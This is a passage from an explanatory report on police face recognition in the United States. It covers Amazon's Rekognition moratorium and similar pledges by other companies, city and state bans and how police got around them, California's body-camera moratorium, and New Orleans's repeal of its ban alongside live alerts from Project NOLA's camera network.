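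The sheriff's office gave the better reply six months later, when it told Gizmodo that it did not set or use a threshold at all. Its system returned the five closest faces however low their scores, according to *About-Face*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog. Amazon had helped design that arrangement, and an Amazon manager then defended it by saying that people reviewed every lead. The company soon published guidelines that again recommended a 99 percent threshold.

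Human review is a more serious defense than the threshold. A detective who receives five candidates knows that most must be wrong. The ACLU's test had no such reviewer, so its 28 false matches do not amount to 28 wrongful arrests. But review protects innocent people only if the detective can reject lookalikes. More than 70 artificial intelligence researchers later signed an open letter urging Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

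### Four promises

In January 2019, over 85 groups wrote to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, asking each to commit not to sell face surveillance to governments. By then Google had announced that it would not sell a general-purpose face recognition product until it had dealt with the dangers. The ACLU's *Pressure Mounts on Amazon, Microsoft, and Google Against Selling Facial Recognition* welcomed the decision but asked Google to rule out any product that governments could use. The groups praised Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, for acknowledging the risks but called the company's proposed safeguards "wholly inadequate". They complained that Amazon had discussed Rekognition with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, and that the FBI was testing it.

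The other three companies acted seventeen months later. On June 8, 2020, IBM told Congress in a letter that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition software, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Two days later, Amazon published a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Amazon exempted organizations that use the service to rescue trafficking victims and reunite missing children with their families, and said it hoped a year would give Congress time to write rules. On June 11, Microsoft's Brad Smith said the company had not been selling face recognition to police and had no plans to do so until there was a national law, Michigan Public (2020) reported.

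| Company | Date | What it ruled out | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | December 2018 | Selling a general-purpose face recognition product | Until it has dealt with the dangers |
| IBM | June 8, 2020 | Offering general-purpose face recognition software | No end date |
| Amazon | June 10, 2020 | Police use of its face recognition | One year; since May 2021, until further notice |
| Microsoft | June 11, 2020 | Selling face recognition to US police | Until there is a national law |

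None of the four companies gave the coalition the commitment it had asked for, which was never to supply governments. IBM came closest by leaving the general market altogether, but its commitment covered only "general-purpose" software, so it could still build software for a single customer. Google and Microsoft gave up only future sales. Amazon made the shortest commitment of the four, but it is the only one known to have cut off police customers.

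### The campaign and the protests

George Floyd died on May 25, 2020, when a Minneapolis police officer knelt on his neck. Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition technology sixteen days later, during nationwide protests. *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) notes that the company did not explain its timing. Amazon's statement did not mention Floyd or the protests, but *Amazon bans police use of its facial-recognition technology for a year* (The Nation, Thailand, 2020) read the phrase "in recent days" as a hint that events had driven the decision.

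The protests almost certainly explain the timing. In two years of letters, petitions and bad publicity, Amazon had conceded little beyond advice about thresholds, and its software had not changed in the two weeks before the company gave way. Three companies are unlikely to have acted in the same week by chance, although IBM's announcement may itself have put pressure on the other two. Congress was also an influence. House Democrats had just introduced a police reform bill that would restrict federal use of face recognition and ban it on police body cameras, and Amazon cited Congress's interest in its statement. As with Axon in 2019, a company had less to lose from a voluntary limit when a law seemed to be on the way.

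The campaign against Rekognition helps explain why the companies responded to the protests by limiting face recognition, which had played no part in Floyd's death. To show concern about policing, they could have given money or limited some other product. But the campaign had already made Rekognition a symbol of racial bias in policing, supplied the figures that reporters repeated that week, and proposed a moratorium as the remedy. The ACLU had asked Congress for one in July 2018. Shareholders had voted on proposals about Rekognition on May 27, two days after Floyd died, so the subject was before Amazon's board anyway. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU's Northern California branch said in a statement that "it took two years for Amazon to get to this point" (ACLU, 2020).

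Google's decision is evidence that a company could act without the protests. But Google had no face recognition business with the police to lose, and its staff had recently forced it to abandon a military drone project. Similar pressure from staff at Amazon had failed on its own. Most likely, the campaign made a limit an option and the protests made Amazon adopt it, probably sooner than it otherwise would have, if it would have at all.

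### Where the limits stand

Congress did not pass the law that Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for. *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reports that Amazon extended its one-year moratorium "until further notice" in May 2021, three weeks before it was due to end. The moratorium was still in the service terms that AWS published in May 2026, about six years after it began.

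Amazon's moratorium is narrower than its 2020 announcement suggested. The announcement covered "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology", but the terms prohibit only the use of Rekognition's face comparison feature "by police departments in connection with criminal investigations", and they exempt searches for missing people. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of the terms for *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* and found the phrase about criminal investigations from June 26, 2020, sixteen days after the announcement. A copy from June 24 did not mention the moratorium, so Amazon never wrote the broader promise into its contracts.

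The terms also contain a separate set of rules for "law enforcement agencies", meaning government bodies whose main work is criminal investigation, arrest and prosecution. When such an agency uses face comparison in a criminal investigation:

- a trained person must examine the evidence independently before taking any action that could affect someone's civil liberties;
- the agency must tell the public how it uses face recognition;
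- it may not keep a particular person under sustained surveillance without a warrant or similar independent review, except in an emergency that threatens death or serious harm.

These rules would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every law enforcement agency, so it seems to let some agencies that are not "police departments" use the feature under conditions. It was unclear from the start whether this included federal agencies. According to Courthouse News, Amazon did not answer questions about this in June 2020.

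In January 2024, a Justice Department inventory revealed that the FBI was using Amazon's Rekognition in a program called Project Tyr. The inventory described a tool for finding nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in lawfully acquired images, and did not mention faces. It is technically plausible that the FBI used Rekognition without face recognition, because each function needs its own permission and a customer can be allowed to search for guns but not people. Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in the inventory showed a violation and that it was false to suggest it had relaxed its moratorium. Amazon did not say whether the moratorium applied to the FBI, and the FBI declined to comment.

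Others have accused Amazon of breaking its promise outright. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, former employee Charles Forrest alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition's biometric services to UK police, which Amazon denies. Biometric Update's *Amazon's quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance*, published in October 2025, says the Justice Department reportedly used Rekognition under contracts that sidestepped the moratorium. Neither claim is settled, and outsiders cannot check them because Amazon does not publish which agencies use face comparison and no independent auditor reports on it.

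The other three limits depend on conditions that are either unmet or controlled by the company itself. Microsoft's reason for refusing US police still applies because there is no national law. Google set no test for when the dangers would be resolved, and it can revise such commitments alone, as it did in 2025 when it withdrew a separate pledge on AI weapons. IBM named no circumstances in which it would return, but nothing prevents it from doing so.

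### Who supplied the police instead

Police departments had never depended on these four companies. In April 2018, a month before the first letter to Amazon, police in Gresham, not far from Washington County, bought similar technology from another vendor. When Amazon extended its moratorium in 2021, The Independent reported that most departments bought their face recognition from "lesser-known firms". NEC, a Japanese company, and IDEMIA, a French one, sold fingerprint and face-matching systems to governments long before Amazon entered the market. Clearview AI, an American start-up, instead lets police search billions of photos copied from websites and social media. It has faced lawsuits and regulators' orders over those photos, but it made no promise like Amazon's.

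It is hard to say how much business moved to these suppliers because of the 2020 limits. Washington County had to stop using Rekognition for criminal investigations, but it was the only police customer that reporters could identify in early 2019. The limits probably changed little for most departments, since those that had never used Amazon had nothing to replace. They may have affected the future market more, because Amazon could have sold cheap searches to thousands of small agencies that already stored their data on its servers. The ACLU ran a test for $12.33, which gives some idea of how low the price could have been.

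Federal agents now do much of what the coalition warned of in 2018, when it said governments would use Rekognition to track immigrants and identify protesters. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to scan the faces of suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters whom they detain. The app searches government databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images. Amazon's moratorium refers to police departments, so it might not stop immigration agents from using Rekognition if they chose to.

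When Amazon extended the moratorium, the ACLU (2021) welcomed the extension but asked the Biden administration and state and local legislatures to end police use of face recognition entirely, "regardless which company is selling it".

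## City and state bans on police face recognition in the United States

In May 2019, a month before Axon made its promise about body cameras, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using face recognition. A city law applies no matter which company supplies the software, but it binds only city departments, and police work constantly with agencies outside the city government.

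### San Francisco's ordinance

Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, sponsored the law. Brian Hofer, who directs the privacy group Secure Justice, helped write it. ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* describes the coalition behind the law as advocates for civil rights, racial justice, immigrants, LGBTQ people and people without housing. The coalition called face surveillance "incompatible with a healthy democracy".

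The police union campaigned against the proposal, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police rally opposition to proposed law*. But Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco* reports that the supervisors spent little time on face recognition and mostly discussed the paperwork that other parts of the law would create for city agencies. Catherine Stefani, a former prosecutor who worried about "politicizing these decisions", cast the only vote against the proposal. It may have passed easily partly because the police had little to give up. They had tested face recognition between 2013 and 2017 but were not using it when the ban passed, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*.

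The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) makes it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology, or any information obtained from it. The ban covers both live and retrospective searches and has no end date. For other surveillance tools, such as license plate readers and drones, the ordinance only requires a published policy and the board's approval. The supervisors justified the stricter treatment of face recognition by finding that its danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits".

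The ordinance has several exemptions:

- It does not cover businesses, residents or federally regulated facilities at the airport and port.
- The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt an investigation by certifying in writing that they need the technology.
- A department that receives a face recognition result by accident does not break the law, provided that it did not ask for the result and reports it in its annual surveillance report.

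Enforcement depends on lawsuits. Under the 2019 text, anyone could ask a court to order the city to comply, after giving the city 30 days' notice. If the plaintiff won, the city had to pay their legal fees.

The board soon had to amend the ban because city employees carried phones that unlock using face recognition. In December 2019 it voted unanimously for *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2019), which lets departments keep such devices if nobody uses the face recognition function. The amendment also ended the right to sue over a violation that the city corrects within 30 days of notice.

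### How the bans spread

Oakland, California, and Somerville, Massachusetts, had passed bans by October 2019, according to the Policing Project's *The growing world of face recognition legislation* (2019). EFF's comparison of 17 local bans shows that later cities copied much of San Francisco's approach but changed its scope and penalties.

| City | Date | Distinctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland, California | July 2019 | Also covers software that infers emotions or associations; people subjected to a search can claim damages |
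| Boston | June 2020 | Police may not ask another agency for a search but may use results they did not request |
| Austin, Texas | June 2020 | The city manager can approve use in cases of imminent danger |
| Portland, Oregon | September 2020 | Also covers private businesses in places open to the public |
| Minneapolis | February 2021 | Bars evidence gathered in breach of the ban from court proceedings |

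Four of these five bans followed George Floyd's death in May 2020. Austin's council adopted its ban in a resolution that also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants. In Minneapolis, where Floyd died, campaigners had been working on a broader surveillance ordinance before the protests. One of them told Vice (*Facial Recognition Is Racist. Why Aren't More Cities Banning It*) that without the events of that summer, it would have been harder to persuade the average middle-aged white resident. As with Amazon's moratorium, the protests created the support needed to win a demand that campaigners had already prepared.

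Portland's ban went furthest. It also covered businesses, because residents had told city staff they were worried about shops and other companies scanning faces. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reports that Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city, which it had never lobbied before. The Portland Business Alliance wanted exceptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks. Bankers wanted to keep giving the police face recognition evidence after robberies. The council refused all these requests but exempted organizations that need the technology to comply with another law, such as the border agency at the airport.

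The spread of city bans stopped after 2021. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023. No agreed figure exists for 2026, partly because groups count different things. The Security Industry Association, a trade group whose members sell the technology, counted 21 cities or counties with bans in 2024, plus Vermont. Its latest guide, *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), lists 23 local jurisdictions and 13 states with laws on face recognition, but these include laws that only set conditions. Probably about 20 local bans are therefore still in force, in a country with thousands of local police departments.

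### State laws

Most states that acted regulated police use of face recognition rather than banning it. Vermont came closest to a ban in 2020, when its legislature prohibited police from using the technology without its permission. However, *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) lists Vermont among the states that allowed searches for serious crimes by the end of 2024. After Governor Charlie Baker held out for exceptions, Massachusetts passed a law in December 2020 that requires a court order for most searches. Maine's 2021 law requires probable cause and limits searches to serious crimes, and it bars police from arresting someone based on a match alone.

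Laperruque, who works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, counted 15 states with some limit on police use. Montana and Utah have gone further than most by requiring a warrant. Laperruque argues that warrants would hinder detectives little, because police mostly want to identify a person recorded on camera committing a crime, and the picture gives a judge grounds to approve the search. The same rule would stop officers from cataloging everyone at a protest.

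A warrant requirement would address one of the main fears behind the city bans while leaving police most of the benefit of face recognition. It would not satisfy campaigners who object to police having the capability at all, and it relies on officers applying for the warrant before they search.

### California's moratorium on body cameras

California is the clearest case of a state acting before a product existed. In 2019, when no major supplier offered face recognition on police body cameras, Phil Ting, a state assembly member from San Francisco, introduced a bill to ban it. The ACLU of Southern California supported the bill, arguing that police forces might add the software to cameras that the public had accepted as a check on officers. Oregon and New Hampshire already had similar laws.

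Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Assembly Bill No. 1215* on October 8, 2019. According to Plural Policy's summary, the law barred police in the state from putting face recognition or other biometric software on officers' cameras, or running it on footage from them, starting January 1, 2020. The ban therefore covered stored footage as well as live video, and was wider than Axon's promise, which did not extend to the company's online archive. Anyone could ask a court to stop a violation, but the law did not provide for damages.

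Ting had first proposed a permanent ban. Wired's *California Bill Would Halt Facial Recognition on Bodycams* reported his explanation that other legislators "wanted to revisit the issue as the technology improves". The Hawaii Tribune-Herald editorial *Police body cams should not be tools of surveillance* (2022) blamed the time limit on pressure from police agencies. Both accounts could be true, since an expiry date suited both the undecided legislators and the police.

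Before the bill passed, Jeremy Gillula, a technologist at EFF who also sat on Axon's ethics board, told Wired that it was easier to argue against the technology while it had obvious flaws, and that an expired moratorium could bring "a flood of facial recognition in bodycams". To extend the moratorium, supporters would have to win the vote again after their most persuasive argument had weakened.

In 2022, State Senator Steven Bradford proposed making California's moratorium permanent. FastDemocracy's *SB 1038* records a vote of 19 to 9 in favor on May 26. The bill needed 21 votes to pass the 40-seat senate, and it failed because 12 senators did not vote. Bradford won the right to a second vote, but the next day the bill went to the inactive file instead. The moratorium expired on January 1, 2023.

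Assemblymember Lori Wilson then introduced a bill to restore it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee warned in an analysis that body cameras, which legislators had encouraged to hold officers accountable, might be used to identify everyone those officers met. Wilson's bill passed the assembly, and on June 20, 2023, a senate committee approved a version lasting until 2027 (Tenth Amendment Center, 2023), but the bill never became law.

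By then the alliance behind the original moratorium had split. Ting was promoting a different bill that would have let police use face recognition under certain rules, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*. The ACLU, Ting's former partner, opposed it and backed Wilson's bill. ACLU of Northern California's *Pass the Freedom from Face Surveillance Act (AB 1034)* states that only "a total prohibition" is a responsible standard. Legislators had intended the moratorium's three years as time to decide what should follow, but neither side got its way, and California was left with no statewide rule on face recognition and body cameras.

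Live face recognition did not spread to police body cameras as soon as California's moratorium ended. Axon's first field trial began almost three years later, in Canada. Technical limits and the company's own caution had probably done more than the law to keep live face recognition off Californian body cameras. The same reasoning does not apply to searches of stored footage, which the moratorium also banned, because they need no special camera.

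### Virginia's reversal

Virginia's legislature voted in 2021 to stop local police from buying or using face recognition unless a state law expressly allowed it. The ban took effect that July. Within months, legislators were working to undo it, according to Biometric Update's *The tide on face biometric bans is turning and keeps turning*. A new law replaced the ban in July 2022. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* describes the new law as mostly "subjective guidelines that allow for broad police use".

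The new law does set some rules. Laperruque lists Virginia as one of only two states that set testing and accuracy standards for the software, and as one of seven where police cannot make an arrest based solely on a match. But the wording of the 2021 law made it easy to reverse. It required police to wait for the legislature's permission, which came a year later. Opponents of the ban only had to argue that the state was ready to write rules, not that the ban had been wrong.

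### The outside-agency loophole

Some cities ban their police from running face recognition but still let them receive results from elsewhere. Whether a ban allows this depends on a few clauses. In early 2021, The Markup examined 17 local bans and found six cities where officials acknowledged that police could receive such results: Pittsburgh, Boston, Madison, Alameda, Northampton and Easthampton.

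Pittsburgh's ordinance does not affect databases and technology that "another government entity" operates, so its police can still use a state system. Council member Ricky Burgess voted for the ordinance but called it "simply for window dressing". In Alameda, an official told the city council that the FBI's software could still help in a crime spree, although the city would not pay for it.

Boston closes part of this gap by forbidding its police to ask another agency for a face recognition search. They can still use a result they did not request if it concerns a specific crime. EFF objects that a department can invite such results by sending a suspect's photo to neighboring agencies.

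Police in cities with bans differ on whether they can use face recognition matches from businesses. Madison police can, according to their spokesperson. Easthampton police accept matches from other police agencies but not from businesses. Northampton's police chief said that police there could use matches from either source. Chad Marlow of the ACLU disagreed, because Northampton's ban covers any use of city resources for face recognition, including an officer's time.

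Under Berkeley's stricter wording, city staff may not "obtain, retain, request, access, or use" face recognition or any information from it, regardless of who ran the search. If they receive a result by accident, they must generally destroy it promptly, and the city must report what happened. By EFF's count, 12 of 17 jurisdictions had no exception for results from outside agencies.

San Francisco's original ordinance also covered any information obtained from face recognition. The December 2019 amendment may have accidentally weakened this. The city's Administrative Code now forbids information obtained from face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, that does not cover a search that another city's police run on their own computers. But in January 2021 the San Francisco police told officers that results from "city or non-city entities" were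 unlawful, with very narrow exceptions.

### Searches in San Francisco and Austin

Officers in San Francisco made such requests anyway. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) disclosed in a letter to the supervisors that two officers had asked outside agencies to identify suspects in two robberies, an assault and a stabbing. The letter describes five searches, three in May 2020 and two in June 2021. A regional intelligence center ran four of them, and the police in neighboring Daly City received the fifth request. None found a match. An officer eventually recognized the stabbing suspect from an alert the department had circulated.

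Poor training explains some of these searches. The ban took effect in July 2019, but the department did not hold its first training on it until September 2020, after the three earlier searches. Poor training cannot explain the June 2021 searches, which came five months after the written reminder to all officers. Internal affairs investigated the first officer, and the city's police accountability agency investigated the second. MacMillan's (2024) Washington Post investigation found that the city imposed no consequences on the department. A spokesperson would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone.

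Austin's police did more, and with more success. Between May 2022 and January 2024 they received at least 13 sets of results from the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away that subscribed to Clearview AI. Emails that MacMillan obtained show at least six explicit requests. Most went to one Leander officer, who had become known among Austin detectives as someone who could run face searches. After one search, a detective replied, "That's him! Thank you very much", and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. Austin's police said that neither the department nor the city had authorized the searches, and promised a review.

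Nobody outside the two departments could see the searches, so better wording would not have prevented them. Austin's resolution already forbade the use of "information obtained" from face recognition. Investigators rarely mention face recognition in police reports, and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it, because the police treat a match as a lead rather than as evidence. A defendant who never learns of a search cannot challenge it, even in a city where the evidence would be inadmissible.

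It is also hard to know whether these cases are rare. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's district attorney until 2022, told MacMillan that officers commonly sent suspects' photos to other agencies, expecting someone to run a search. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". In at least one case, in 2020, the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center answered a San Francisco bulletin about a gunman by sending a name from its face recognition software. Police said that several officers had already recognized the man. The center's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that it searches every photo it receives with an identification request, so a San Francisco officer only has to ask who someone is.

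Even so, San Francisco has admitted to only five face recognition searches in almost four years, while the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, ran more than 1,000 in a single year. Unless San Francisco's hidden searches outnumber the known ones many times over, the ban has sharply limited how often the city's detectives use face recognition.

### San Francisco's ban under pressure

Secure Justice sued San Francisco in 2024, alleging that police had broken the ban more often than they admitted, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. The case was still open in autumn 2025. By then, Supervisor Matt Dorsey had proposed ending the award of legal fees to people who win suits under the ordinance. Dorsey told The Voice of San Francisco that the fee provision encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits" and rewarded the advocates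 who had written it. Without the provision, a group would have to pay its own lawyers to bring a case that could not win it damages.

Little else enforces the ban. San Francisco's own audit, *Surveillance Technology Report* (2025), found that no office was responsible for monitoring compliance with the surveillance law. In July 2026, the San Francisco Public Press article *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* reported that Dorsey's bill was still pending and that supervisors were about to consider replacing the annual audits with one every five years.

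Voters also loosened the law in March 2024 by approving Proposition E, which removes police drones and public safety cameras from the surveillance chapter of the city code, as long as the city's separate rules for those devices also exempt them. The news site SFist took this to mean that police may fly drones with face recognition. But the code still contains the ban, which applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, so a court could decide that the ban covers drones and cameras too.

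### The police case and the evidence on crime

Police and their suppliers argue that bans leave serious crimes unsolved. The Security Industry Association says face recognition has helped find missing children, fight human trafficking and catch sexual predators. Baker defended the exceptions in Massachusetts by pointing to the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, when the FBI asked for help identifying rioters and Miami detectives ran their faces through Clearview. Sena told MacMillan that if his analysts have a possible name for a murder suspect, they are "not going to just sit on it".

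These examples show that the software sometimes gives detectives a name they lacked, but not that it reduces crime or raises the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police solve. Police would have identified some suspects anyway, as in San Francisco's stabbing case, and a correct name does not always lead to a conviction. Austin's results include a man charged with robbing a store who told MacMillan he was innocent, though prosecutors said his hand tattoo and clothing matched the robber's.

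The bans are a poor test of whether face recognition affects crime. San Francisco's police were not using it in 2019, so a change in the city's crime figures after the ban could not come from losing it. Comparing cities with and without the technology is also difficult, because departments that buy it often buy other equipment or hire more detectives at about the same time, and crime may already be rising when they do. Secret borrowing makes the comparison less reliable too, since Austin would count as a city without face recognition while its detectives were receiving matches. A convincing study would need records of every search, including failed ones, and would have to follow similar cases with and without a search. San Francisco's ordinance requires departments to report crime statistics for the surveillance tools it permits, but there are no such reports for face recognition because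 it is banned.

### Federal agents and federal law

No city or state can forbid federal agents to use face recognition. Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* explains that states can regulate their own agencies and local governments, but not how federal agencies use federal equipment and databases. In a joint operation, a ban might prevent local officers from using face recognition on their body camera footage while the federal agents beside them scan the same faces.

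Immigration agents scan faces with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. Loyola University Chicago's *Evolving Technology in Law Enforcement* notes that agents can use it to learn a person's immigration status and make an arrest on the spot. According to the Reason Foundation, they have reportedly scanned protesters, legal observers and people in their own homes. A city can refuse to share its own footage and photos, but agents can use the app without them.

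Only Congress can set such limits by statute, and it has repeatedly declined to. It did not pass an earlier EFF-supported bill that would have stopped federal agencies from using face recognition and withheld some funding from states and cities that used it. In February 2026, legislators proposed to ban biometric surveillance by immigration officers and to delete the data already collected. EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics* lists two further efforts in September 2026, one led by Representative Pramila Jayapal and a bill from Senator Edward Markey.

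The White House has tried to stop states from regulating AI. President Trump signed an executive order to that end in December 2025, and in March 2026 the administration urged Congress to replace state laws with a national standard. The order does not override any state law, according to a 2026 summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which also found no action by the task force meant to challenge such laws in court. Bans on police face recognition are probably less vulnerable to these efforts than most AI laws, because a city that adopts one is instructing its own employees. Congress could more easily override Portland's rule for private businesses.

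## New Orleans: a ban, its repeal and live face recognition by a private network

New Orleans banned police face recognition in December 2020. Nineteen months later, it allowed police to use it again for investigating violent crimes. The new rules did not permit live face recognition. But by early 2023, a private nonprofit was scanning faces in the French Quarter and sending alerts to police officers' phones.

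### A ban after years of denials

The New Orleans police denied for years that they used face recognition. In November 2020 The Lens, a local news site, revealed that detectives could get searches through the FBI and the Louisiana State Police. The Lens' *City releases dozens of pages of emails on police use* dates the arrangement with the state police to at least 2018. The city defended its denials by saying it did not own the software. Police Superintendent Shaun Ferguson said he had not known his department had access to it.

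A month after the revelation, the council passed a ban by 6 votes to 1. Council member Jason Williams had drafted it with Eye on Surveillance, a local privacy group. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, their first version would have required approval and regular reports for every surveillance tool the city used, but the council removed those parts. The final ordinance banned face recognition and three other technologies:

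- predictive policing software, which forecasts crimes, offenders or victims;
- cell-site simulators, which imitate phone towers to intercept calls;
- characteristic tracking, which follows people or vehicles by features such as clothing, size or color.

City officials could not use these technologies or any information derived from them. They could still use evidence from face recognition if the city had neither requested it nor known that someone was producing it.

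Ferguson wanted the council to wait while he wrote a policy. He compared a face search to publishing a suspect's photo, because the public also misidentifies people. Williams and Council member Helena Moreno replied that the ban should come first and could last until the city had a full policy or the software became more reliable and less biased. Marvin Arnold of Eye on Surveillance did not think better software would settle the matter, and said the real story was that the police had been "lying to us for years".

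### What became legal in 2022

Support for the ban weakened as killings increased. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) reported that homicide reports were 67 percent higher over two years than in the previous two. Ferguson asked the council to repeal the ban. According to EPIC (2022), a coalition led by the digital rights group Fight for the Future urged the council to keep it, arguing that the banned tools had no demonstrated effect on crime.

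On July 21, 2022, the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use face recognition and cell-site simulators to investigate 39 listed crimes, including murder, rape, stalking and battery of a police officer, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. Eugene Green, who proposed the change, said that new police procedures were an adequate safeguard. JP Morrell and Lesli Harris, who voted against it, had wanted a judge's approval for each use, regular reports on whether the technology worked, and protection for same-sex couples and people seeking abortions.

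Two weeks later the council unanimously adopted part of what they had asked for. The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* reports that the ordinance bars police from using face recognition to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults. It also requires police to report every quarter how often they requested searches and whether arrests followed. The council dropped the requirement for a judge's approval because the criminal court's judges said they did not know enough about the technology.

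| Technology | Ordinance of December 2020 | Rules from August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Face search from a stored image | Banned | Allowed for 39 listed crimes |
| Live face recognition | Banned | Banned |
| Cell-site simulators | Banned | Allowed for 39 listed crimes |
| Characteristic tracking | Banned | Banned |
| Predictive policing | Banned | Banned |

For each permitted face search, officers must send a still image to a state-run center in Baton Rouge. Trained examiners there compare it with a database and report a match only if at least two of them agree. According to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), since October 2022 this process had helped in only one case that led to an arrest. Investigators complained that it took too long and often found no match.

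### Project NOLA's alerts

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009. Homes, businesses and churches host its roughly 5,000 cameras, and its staff monitor the video from an office on the University of New Orleans campus. The city does not pay the group and has no formal contract with it. After a local woman left Project NOLA $87,000, Lagarde bought cameras that can recognize a face from about 700 feet away. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* reports that about 200 cameras now run face recognition, mainly in the French Quarter and nearby business districts.

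Lagarde built a database of faces, partly from police mugshots, and the cameras compared passers-by with a watch list drawn from it. When the software found a possible match, it sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones. The officers quickly looked the person up, went to the location and tried to make an arrest. Lagarde says police could not run their own searches or change the watch list.

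Project NOLA claimed in 2023 to have more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals" in its database. By December 2025, the lists that trigger alerts had about 250 people on them, according to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* Some were wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde had chosen others himself because he believed they were involved in serious crime. He told NPR that the system produced hundreds of hits on busy days. If one in a hundred of those hits were wrong, his staff would have to catch several mistakes on each busy day.

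The Washington Post reconstructed one case from 2024. A detective investigating a stolen cellphone sent Lagarde still images of the thief. Lagarde used clothing recognition to find better footage, then face recognition to find a possible name. The detective found matching photos on social media and got an arrest warrant. Lagarde put the man on the watch list, and a few days later a camera detected him in the French Quarter and alerted the police, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty to theft. The police report credited Lagarde with helping to identify him but did not mention face recognition or the alert.

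### Whether the alerts broke the ordinance

Williams, who had sponsored the 2020 ban, was district attorney when the alerts became public, and he defended them. He told the Post that a call from Lagarde was no different from one from a "Miss Johnson" who sees a crime through her window. Other officials argued that police had not broken the ordinance because they only received tips and neither owned the cameras nor had a contract with Lagarde.

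That defense might cover an unexpected phone call, but it does not fit the cellphone case, in which a detective asked for help, or officers who installed an app to receive alerts. The 2022 rules required police to send face searches to the state center, limited the searches to listed crimes and prohibited general surveillance. Project NOLA's cameras scanned everyone, and the Post found at least four arrests that led only to nonviolent charges. The police also left all the arrests the Post examined out of their mandatory reports to the council.

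Anne Kirkpatrick, who had succeeded Ferguson, told Lagarde by email on April 8, 2025, to turn off the automated alerts until she was sure they were legal. She said a captain had raised the problem during a review. The Post published its findings in May but had been requesting records about the alerts since February, so its reporting may have prompted the review. Lagarde's staff continued to give police the locations of wanted people by phone, text and email.

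### The attempt to authorize live use

Kirkpatrick then asked the council to change the law. She preferred a system run by the city, telling NPR that "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". Green and Oliver Thomas, another council member, proposed an ordinance that would have let police either build their own live system or contract with Project NOLA. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reports that police could have used live face recognition to find missing people and investigate 49 actual or attempted crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The ordinance would have barred them from using it for immigration enforcement or to investigate abortions or consensual sex.

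An undated draft policy, the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, allowed officers to use face recognition to locate someone who was missing, wanted on an arrest warrant or about to cause serious injury. They could also use it to investigate a listed crime if a lieutenant approved. The draft required them to log each use and barred them from arresting anyone on a match alone, but it did not require a judge's approval.

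The ACLU of Louisiana, Eye on Surveillance and EPIC campaigned against the proposal. They argued that no other American city had authorized live face recognition and that a department that had ignored modest limits should not get more power. The sponsors' promise about immigration was weak because a state law, Act 399, had made it a felony from August 1, 2025, for local officials to refuse certain requests from immigration authorities. A federal court agreement still shielded the city's police from that law, but the city was trying to end it. Morrell said he would vote no because the ordinance could not protect people from the state law. Green said he trusted the police and the oversight in place.

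After the backlash, the proposal came off the council's agenda in June. According to the opponents' campaign page, Action Network's *Stop Ordinance 35,137*, the council later scheduled a vote for August 21 and postponed it to September 11, but Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew the ordinance on August 21. His campaign said the ordinance needed more study, including of the state immigration law.

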